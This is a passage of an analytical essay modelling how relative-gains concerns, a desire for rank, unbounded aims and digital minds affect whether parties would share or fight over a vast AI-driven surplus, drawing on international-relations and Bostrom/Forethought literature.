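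Arming increases too. In the earlier contest, where each party's share depends on its arms, a party with this utility buys 1 + θ times as many arms as one that ignores its rival. The size of the surplus still makes no difference.

B is also less willing to accept a small share. If B ignores A's wealth, it prefers a tenth of the total to a clash once G is above 5. With θ = 0.5, G has to be above 45, and with θ = 0.9, above about 2 billion. So at G = 1000 and θ = 0.9, B would rather both parties fell back to one unit than hold 200 units while A held 1,800. Greed is risky again, as Drexler says, but the risk doesn't make the parties share, because they are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

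Threats also become more credible. Suppose that if A carried out a threat, A would lose a tenth of its holdings and B would lose nine tenths. A would prefer not to carry it out if it ignored B's wealth, but would prefer to do so if θ were above about 0.05.

### Comfort and rank

These results depend on A caring about the ratio of its wealth to B's, which doesn't change when both grow by the same factor. A might instead begrudge B its standard of living. If both parties' living standards level off with γ = 2, and A subtracts θ times B's utility from its own, A's break-even risk at G = 1000 is 0.5 percent at θ = 0.5 and 3.9 percent at θ = 0.9. Both parties live almost as well as they can under either division, so A has little to gain from a better one. This kind of envy therefore matters less as the surplus grows, at least until θ gets very close to 1.

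A desire for rank doesn't fade in this way. Suppose A doesn't mind B being comfortable, but values being clearly ahead of B, rather than level with it, as much as doubling its present holdings. At G = 1000, A's break-even risk rises from 7.8 to 16 percent if the rest of its utility is logarithmic, and from 0.04 to 33 percent if γ = 2. The party whose material wants level off faster accepts the larger risk, because once it is rich it wants little else besides being first. A high γ gave Drexler's argument its strongest support in most of the earlier calculations, but even a modest desire for rank can cancel that support.

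Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI will make any work cheap if people can measure its results, and that some human work will move to activities whose value comes from status, human connection and coordination. If they are right, people could focus more on status as goods become cheaper, but we still wouldn't know how much a government would risk for it.

### The relative-gains debate

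Political scientists have long argued about whether states care about the gaps between them. *Realists* emphasize that no world government protects states from one another, so they expect states to worry about *relative gains*, or how much they gain compared with others. *Liberal institutionalists* expect states to care mainly about *absolute gains*, or how much better off they become, and think institutions can help them cooperate.

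Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) makes the realist case that a state will reject an arrangement that would bring it large gains if it expects its partners to gain more. He modeled a state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. He believed k was above zero even between allies.

Abundance has a different effect in Grieco's formula than in the logarithmic one. If both parties gain equally, there is no gap between them, so shared growth keeps its full value however high k is. But an unequal division of a vast total creates a vast gap. If k is above one eighth, B would rather keep the present situation than accept a tenth of any total, however large. An equal split of a vast total can still be very attractive to B.

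Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula doesn't quite match his verbal rule. Suppose a deal would give a state 25 units and its partner 60. Under the verbal rule the state should refuse, but under the formula with k = 0.7 its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it should accept. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without a deal. Even a state that hates to see an ally gain more from an alliance will sign if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy.

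Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to trace states' concern about gaps to the constraints they face, rather than assuming that states like or dislike gaps. In a small example, A and B each have one unit and care only about their own holdings, with linear utility. A joint project would raise A to 2.2 units and B to 1.1. A could then attack, and because it would have twice B's wealth, it would have an 80 percent chance of taking everything that survived the war.

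If a war would destroy a tenth of the total, A expects 2.38 units from attacking, more than the 2.2 it would have without a war. To prevent the attack, B would have to give up enough to leave itself with only 0.92 units, so it refuses the project. If a war would destroy a fifth, A expects only 2.11 units and has no reason to attack, so B accepts. B wants the same thing in both cases, but an observer who saw it reject a profitable deal in the first might conclude that it cared about rank.

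A larger surplus helps in this example. If the project gave A 2,000 units and B 1,000, B would accept even if war caused only small losses, because it could buy A off and still keep 840. That supports Drexler, as long as A makes only one demand. As the last section showed, A could take the rest through repeated demands.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, draws on Powell to argue that much of the debate confuses causes with effects. How much a state worries about gaps between itself and others depends on how secure it is, so that worry can't be treated as the underlying cause. The post also criticises both sides for defending assumptions about what states want, which are hard to test by observing how states behave.

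An essay published by E-International Relations argues that globalization is making absolute gains more important, because it makes war more expensive and states therefore less willing to fight. AI might reverse this if it let a country make at home what it now buys from its rivals, since a war would then interrupt less trade.

Even states that don't want to conquer anyone may care about relative military strength. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states whose arms also influence how they settle a set of disputed issues. These states can agree to limit arms, but each must keep enough to deter an attack. When a state spends more on deterrence, it enjoys peace less and has less to lose by attacking, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. The rival's extra spending then has the same effect on the rival, which raises the amount of arms the first state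 needs.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more. Suppose a deal would make A 10 percent richer and B 20 percent richer, and A has θ = 0.9. If B is A's only rival, A refuses. If there are ten equal parties and A compares itself with the average of the other nine, A accepts, because it falls behind one rival and moves ahead of eight.

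In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco claimed that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions, and Snidal replied with a further proof that didn't rely on them. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) also objected, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that new states now usually appear when an old one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. He found that under these assumptions, concern about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions even as the number of states grows.

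AI may involve so few parties that this dispute matters less. A bargain between the United States and China would be close to the two-party case, where Snidal agrees that concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder. He also allows that this concern may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter much more than the rest.

### Surveys about income

The debate about states leaves open whether people value rank when their security isn't at stake. Solnick and Hemenway (1998) surveyed people about this in *Is more always better?*. According to Harvard Magazine, 257 staff, faculty members and students at the School of Public Health answered 12 questions, each a choice between two imaginary worlds. In one, the respondent had twice as much of something as other people. In the other, the respondent had twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else.

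When the question was about income, 48 percent chose the first world, giving up half of their possible income to be ahead. If other people in the second world had twice the respondent's income, someone with the logarithmic utility above would choose the first world when θ is greater than one third. When θ is one third, A's break-even risk in the thousandfold case is about 20 percent.

That figure is only a rough guide. The respondents' answers had no consequences for them, and they were comparing themselves with a whole society, while A has a single rival. The survey also doesn't show how many of them valued rank for itself rather than for its practical advantages. For example, a person with twice everybody else's income can outbid them for a house near a good school.

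Later surveys found that how much people care about relative position depends on the good. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes two of them. In 2007, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson reported that, in a random sample of Swedes, income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not. In 2005, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman reported that houses and cars were more positional than holidays and insurance, with income in between, though people still cared considerably about their relative position in holidays and insurance.

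The Swedish result for car safety is interesting because realists think states compete over safety. A driver can be safe when other drivers are equally safe. If Drexler is right about defence, a state could be safe in the same way, and might then care about gaps with other states only out of pride.

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes the idea that people would sacrifice real income for a high relative income. It reports extensive new survey results and argues that people's actual choices show that they care about real income. Because people don't have to live with their answers to hypothetical questions, evidence from actual choices deserves some weight.

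### Paying to win

In laboratory contests, people bid real money for a prize. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed these experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found that participants usually spend more than the standard theory predicts, with a median overbidding rate of 72 percent. If the two parties in Tullock's contest overspent by that much, each would spend 43 percent of the prize instead of 25 percent, and together they would use up 86 percent of it.

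Sheremeta lists several possible explanations, including mistakes, distorted ideas about probability, concern about what others get, and a *utility of winning* that is separate from the money. Experimenters can test for a utility of winning by asking people to bid for a prize of zero. Anyone who cared only about money would bid nothing, so a positive bid suggests that the person will pay just to win, although it could also come from confusion or boredom. People who bid more for the zero prize also tend to bid more for a cash prize.

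If a party valued winning for its own sake, its arming would stay above some minimum however large the surplus grew. Suppose A has γ = 2, the total has grown a thousandfold, and the winner of a contest gets 90 percent of it while the loser gets the rest. The difference between winning and losing is worth so little to A that A would hardly arm. If winning itself were also worth 5 percent of A's present holdings to A, it would buy about twelve times as many arms, and further growth would do little to reduce its arming.

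People who overbid in a laboratory lose a few dollars, and most have no advisers. A government has staff to point out its mistakes, so confusion may explain less of its behaviour. But the selection of leaders favours people who want power, and it may also favour people who enjoy winning.

### Keeping a rank and changing one

Drexler responds to the problem of status by arguing that very unequal wealth can persist while everyone lives well. To test this, suppose that A now has 1.5 of the two units and B has 0.5. If both holdings grow a thousandfold, A has 1,500 units and B has 500. A is still three times as rich as B, and B is far richer than anyone is today. Both gain (1 − θ) × ln G, so both prefer this future to the present unless θ is 1.

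This should please A, which keeps its rank and gets the surplus as well. B may not be pleased, because proportional growth has not improved its position relative to A, and if that is what B wanted, more wealth does not make up for it. With θ = 0.5, B would accept a 32 percent risk of falling back to its half unit for a chance to change places with A. With θ = 0, it would accept a 14 percent risk.

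An equal split would please B, but with θ = 0.9, A would prefer today's world, in which it is three times as rich as B, to one where each has 1,000 units. No division of the surplus gives both parties the rank they want, so Drexler's reply works only if the party that is behind doesn't much mind staying behind.

The 1993 border agreement between China and India, which the blog post on relative gains discusses, is a small example of this difficulty. It reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. Both countries benefited from the goodwill that followed, but China kept the territory it held and India got less than it wanted.

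The reply also assumes that wealth ratios persist, but AI could change them. A country in second place might see AI as a rare opportunity to become first, and the country in first place would fear being overtaken. In a world economy that grew by 3.5 percent a year, neither could expect its rank to change so quickly.

Rank can sometimes be divided, since one country can lead in wealth and another in science, and each may decide that its own field matters most. But this works best when the parties care about different measures, and the surveys suggest that many people care about the same one, income.

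Parties that want to be ahead can still agree to limits that leave their ranks unchanged. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that people who spend to get ahead often impose large, tangible costs on others, and recommends charges like those on pollution. No authority can impose such charges on governments, but two governments could agree to halve their weapons. If their shares depend on the ratio of their weapons, those shares would stay the same and both governments would save money.

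The same reasoning applies to a pause in AI development. Two parties with θ = 1 would get nothing from sharing a thousandfold surplus equally, so they would give up nothing by agreeing not to build the AI and would avoid the risk of a catastrophe. They would need a way to check on each other, since each would have a strong incentive to cheat.

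## When the parties' wants have no limit

Some aims have no limit even for a party with no rival to outdo. Someone who wants to create as many good lives as possible, or to put a temple to their god on every planet, would gain as much from a second galaxy as from the first. Such a party has linear utility, so its break-even risk never falls below 44 percent.

### Satiable and unbounded values

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) calls some human values "resource-satiable", meaning that limited resources can satisfy them almost completely. He contrasts these with the values of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and would always have a use for more metal. Bostrom and colleagues used the same term in 2018 for values that a rich state could satisfy with a tiny part of its income.

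Bostrom also saw that people's wants might become harder to satisfy. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, diminishing returns make compromise easier, but returns may diminish less in future. Extra entertainment adds little for people today because they soon run out of time to enjoy it, but future resources might buy more time.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought argues that very rich people will spend most of their wealth on whichever want makes extra spending lose value most slowly. That want could be generous, since a donor can always help one more person. But someone might want to create thousands of blissful copies of themselves, or to collect galaxies. What today's billionaires give away doesn't suggest that wealth makes people mostly generous. Forethought estimates that they give about 50 billion dollars a year,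 or 6 percent of what their 16 trillion dollars would earn at a 5 percent return.

### A party with both kinds of want

Suppose A's utility is

1 − 1/c + c/1,000,000,

where c is its holdings. The first part, 1 − 1/c, is the γ = 2 formula and has a ceiling. The last term is an unbounded aim that gains the same amount from every unit. At A's present holdings, another unit adds a million times as much to the satiable part as to the unbounded aim. An economist who studied A's choices today would measure a γ of 2 and never notice the unbounded aim. But at 1,000 units the two are equally important, and beyond that A wants more mainly for the sake of the unbounded aim.

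The table gives A's break-even risk when failure returns A to one unit. It also shows what a slightly better fallback is worth to A under Nash's bargaining rule, as a percentage of what the same resources are worth to A today. In the second calculation, B has the same utility function as A, and both parties' fallbacks are one unit.

| G | Break-even risk | Value of a better fallback |
|---|---|---|
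| 10 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 1 million | 29% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 44% | 50% |

A larger surplus first weakens A's incentive to grab and then restores it, with the break-even risk lowest when G is about 750. The value of a better fallback recovers sooner, because once marginal utility has almost stopped falling, whatever B concedes is worth as much to A as its earlier units were. If the unbounded aim had a weight of one billionth instead of one millionth, the break-even risk would still reach 29 percent, but only when the total had grown a billionfold.

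This gives the parties a reason to bargain early. Forethought points out that people with a similar mixture of wants might get most of what they want from a bargain made now, but would be much harder to satisfy once they were rich. In the example, if failure would leave A as poor as it is today, A would accept a 29 percent risk of failure to gain the extra share of a millionfold total. If A's satiable wants were already secure, it would accept a 44 percent risk, because only its unbounded aim would be at stake.

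### Whose wants a company or a state serves

Even when a company's wants don't level off, its owners' wants do. Owners who spread their money are more willing to let the company take risks, but an enormous surplus partly undoes this effect. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility has 1 percent of her wealth in company A and the rest in assets that don't grow. If the total grows by half, she would want the company to accept a 70 percent risk for the extra share, almost the same as the 71 percent for linear utility, because she would hardly notice if the company failed. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split would make her stake in A about nine tenths of her wealth, and she would want the company to accept a risk of no more than 19 percent.

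An investor who owns equal stakes in companies A and B doesn't care how they divide the total. Money that either company spends on winning a larger share is a pure loss to her, and a catastrophe would destroy both investments. A company that served such an investor would stay out of the contest. But managers who try to raise their own company's share price, perhaps because they own some of the shares, would act as though they had linear utility.

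The risk a government will accept depends heavily on which factions have a veto. Suppose one faction cares about the comfort of a fixed number of citizens, with γ = 2, and another wants to spread an ideology without limit. If the government adds up their utilities and gives the ideology a weight of one millionth, it behaves like A in the table and accepts a 29 percent risk when the total grows a millionfold. If each faction has a veto, the government will accept a risk of only about one in two million, because the first faction has almost nothing to gain from the extra share. The ideologues could therefore make the government accept far more risk by removing the first faction's veto, even if nobody's wants changed.

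Companies and states also can't spread their risks as easily as investors can. Bostrom and colleagues note that a firm or country may be heavily committed to one industry and unable to change course quickly. This might make it cautious, or desperate if AI threatened that industry. They add that some parties will make big bets, and that a winner could displace even the richest and best-diversified party. So the parties that end up with most of the resources may be more willing to gamble than those that hold them now.

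### The number of reachable stars

The unbounded aim matters only if the total can grow far beyond a thousandfold. That might be difficult on Earth alone, but Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that self-replicating spacecraft could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, assuming no other civilization has got there first. That is more than a hundred million stars for every person alive. They say these resources could support about 10^35 human lives, or vastly more minds running on computers.

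This supply is finite, so A's utility would have a maximum after all, but that maximum is so far beyond the last row of the table that it would not restrain A. The finite supply also creates the conflict, since parties with endless resources wouldn't need to divide them.

Most of the reachable stars are so far away that a party must be extremely patient to care about them. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, something that arrives in 10,000 years is worth less than one part in 10^43 of what it would be worth today. A government that discounted the future at this rate would ignore nearly all of the reachable stars. Bostrom and colleagues expect more parties to become patient if people can live extremely long lives, or if reliable commitments let today's decisions shape the distant future. Reliable commitments could therefore give the parties more to bargain over, as well as make a bargain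 easier to keep.

The parties may divide distant resources long before anyone reaches them. Forethought mostly imagines bargaining before widespread space settlement, when people would trade claims to the resources. This would create the single large decision that Drexler's argument requires. But the total at stake would be so large that A's unbounded aim would already dominate A's choices. Whoever controlled the early claims could also shape everything that followed.

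Even a party whose values have a ceiling can behave as though it had linear utility. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests that someone might value the total amount of good in the universe, with diminishing returns, and believe that most of it is beyond their control. Anything they add is then too small to change how much the next addition is worth. A has no reason to think this way about its own comfort, but it might about lives it considers equally good wherever they are.

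### Digital minds

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses another reason why marginal utility might not fall. Some *digital minds*, meaning AI systems with interests that matter morally, might be *super-beneficiaries*, which turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than any human can.

Digital minds could be cheap to support and quick to copy. If their numbers grew until each had barely enough to live on, their claims to public support would be "effectively insatiable", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. A basic income that treated humans and digital minds equally could then fall below what a human needs to survive.

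Copying can make A's utility linear even if every individual's wants level off. Suppose each of A's citizens has γ = 2. If A's wealth grows a thousandfold and its population stays the same, one more unit of resources adds only a millionth as much welfare as it does today. But if the population also grows a thousandfold, each citizen has as much as now, and one more unit adds as much welfare as it does today. A government that wanted to maximize total welfare could always use a larger share to create and support more citizens.

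Individuals could also keep benefiting from more wealth. Digital minds might run thousands of times faster than human brains, so one could experience thousands of years in a single calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains to be close to proportional to the spending until the technology nears its limits. If a leader could become such a mind, a larger share of the wealth would buy more years of experience, which would make seizing that share more tempting. Expensive life-extending treatments would have the same effect.

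Shulman and Bostrom mostly ask what humans would owe to digital minds, rather than predict what governments will want. A government might ignore the minds' interests and treat them as equipment, and then their wants would not keep its marginal utility high. But if the minds could vote, they might soon outnumber human voters, and the government would have to serve their wants too.

### What an unbounded party could lose

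A party with an unbounded aim has more to lose in a catastrophe than anyone else. With a billionfold surplus, an equal split is worth about 1,001 to A in the mixed case, and just 1 of that comes from its satiable wants. Each added percentage point of catastrophe risk lowers A's expected value by about 10, which is ten times the most its satiable wants could be worth. A would give up a great deal for safety if it could do so without losing its half.

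Such a party should also be willing to wait if it is patient. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, the discount rate accounts for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent monthly hurdle, so perfectly patient laboratories would still race almost as hard. But under a rule that bound them all, they would accept any delay that reduced the danger. A party with unlimited wants can therefore strongly support an enforceable pause and still compete dangerously if there isn't one.

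A party with unlimited wants would be most dangerous if its rival planned to use everything for purposes the party considers worthless, because defeat would then be nearly as bad for it as a catastrophe.

### Trade between satiable and unbounded parties

The parties may not have to compete for the same things. In an example from Forethought, most people want a future much like a better version of the present, while a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

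Suppose the total grows a millionfold, A has linear utility and B has γ = 2. An equal split gives each party a million units. If B kept only 10,000 units and let A have the rest, B would lose about as much utility as if it lost 0.01 percent of what it owns today. B might agree to this in return for something small, such as first choice of the resources near Earth.

A's holdings would nearly double, so it would have much less reason to fight. A would accept a 0.5 percent risk of falling back to one unit to take B's last 10,000 units, whereas with its original half it would accept a 50 percent risk to take everything. Drexler's conclusion can therefore hold even if one party's wants have no limit, as long as the other's are easy to satisfy.

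Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar compromise, in which humans get 0.01 percent of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. They suggest that this would be 99.99 percent as good as possible for someone who wants the greatest total welfare, and perhaps more than 90 percent as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view. The compromise depends on an extremely large surplus. In the running example, if the total grew a thousandfold, 0.01 percent of it would be a fifth of a unit, which is less than B has today. The total would have to grow 5,000-fold for B to break even.

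Whoever holds the other 99.99 percent could also take the rest later. Shulman and Bostrom regard this as the harder problem and suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. B would have to trust that these minds, and any minds they designed, would keep wanting to uphold it.

A party whose wants have no limit may still give a little away to serve its own aims. Bostrom's paperclip-making AI has 100 billion galaxies and a weak second aim that distant AIs could satisfy with few resources. Fully satisfying this aim would raise the AI's utility by a tenth. Bostrom calculates that the AI would give up a billion galaxies to satisfy one hundredth of the aim. By his formula the figure should be about 100 million, because a hundredth of a tenth is one part in a thousand. He then supposes that only a millionth of what the AI gives up benefits humans. Humanity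 would still get 100 galaxies, or 1,000 if his figure of a billion is used.

The second aim keeps its influence in this example because it multiplies the value of the paperclips. In the mixed case above, A adds its two kinds of want together, so the satiable part becomes negligible as A gets richer. A rich party's generosity could depend on how it combines its aims, which would be hard to discover by watching it while it was poor.

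Trade may also leave satiable parties with few resources. In a 2026 article, Forethought expects them to prefer a secure share near Earth to a larger but riskier share far away, and to trade away most of what they could have had. They might be content with this, but the unbounded parties, to whom Drexler's argument applies least, would then hold most of what was left to fight over.

### Aims that the parties share

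Parties with unlimited wants can still cooperate if they share an aim. In an example from Forethought, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with copies of themselves or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values their own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Without an agreement, they all make copies. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

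The gain from agreeing to fund a shared good depends on the number of parties. With only A and B, an agreement doubles the amount of the shared good each gets for what it contributes, so both benefit only if each values the shared good more than half as much as its private aims. Even then, A may be tempted to break the agreement. Suppose both have linear utility and A values the shared good 60 percent as much as its own aim. A would accept up to a 38 percent risk of failure to take 90 percent of the total for itself, compared with 44 percent if they shared no aims. If A valued the shared good 90 percent as much, it would accept only a 9 percent risk.

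In a larger group, everybody would like the others to pay for the shared good. Governments solve this problem with taxes, but no government could tax both the United States and China. Forethought initially hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute.

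Shared aims can also strengthen a party against its rivals. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a benefit that everyone in the world values. If there are a billion such nationalists among 10 billion people, they do better cooperating with one another than joining a worldwide agreement. Two countries could each be full of cooperative people and still have conflicting aims.

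### Opposed aims

If two parties have no aims in common and both have linear utility, trade can at most double the value each gets from its share, and only if they find a use of the same resources that serves both aims almost perfectly. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods. Either would probably find it easier to trade with an environmentalist, because no single act of worship can serve both gods.

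These parties still have a reason not to fight. A party with linear utility values a guaranteed half of the total as much as an even chance of getting all of it, so if war destroys anything, two equally strong parties do better by dividing the total. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues more generally that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than in a winner-takes-all fight. But unlike a party whose wants level off, these parties keep wanting a larger share, so each still has a reason to arm before they negotiate.

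The conflict is worse if each party objects to what the other does with its resources. Suppose B thinks A's temples are evil, and each unit of resources A spends on them harms B half as much as a unit of B's own resources benefits B. B would rather keep today's world than accept a tenth of any larger total, because the harm from A's 90 percent would outweigh the benefit of B's share. Giving A the distant galaxies wouldn't help, since B would object to temples there too.

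Opposed aims also make threats more powerful. In the earlier case, A could win only a small share of a vast total by threatening what B owns today, because B had only one unit to lose. But A can also threaten to create things that B hates, and the harm can grow with A's resources. Forethought considers such threats more worrying than threats to withhold something good, because a threat to cause harm is usually more powerful for the same resources.

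For example, suppose A and B have linear utility and are bargaining over 2,000 units, and each would have 100 units if the talks failed. Under Nash's rule, each gets 1,000 units. Now suppose A commits that, if the talks fail, it will spend 10 of its 100 units on something that harms B as much as losing 200 units. A's share rises to 1,095 units, and A never has to carry out the threat if B believes it.

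If some threats fail and A carries them out, the damage could be enormous, depending on how heavily bad outcomes count. Forethought calculates that spending 1 percent of all resources on the worst possible threats would lower the value of the future by only two percentage points if good and bad outcomes counted equally. If bad outcomes counted 100 times as much, the same spending would make the whole future worse than nothing. People who care about what happens everywhere are the most exposed to such threats. If B cared only about its own comfort and could defend its 10,000 units, it would have no reason to give up anything to prevent what A did in a distant galaxy.
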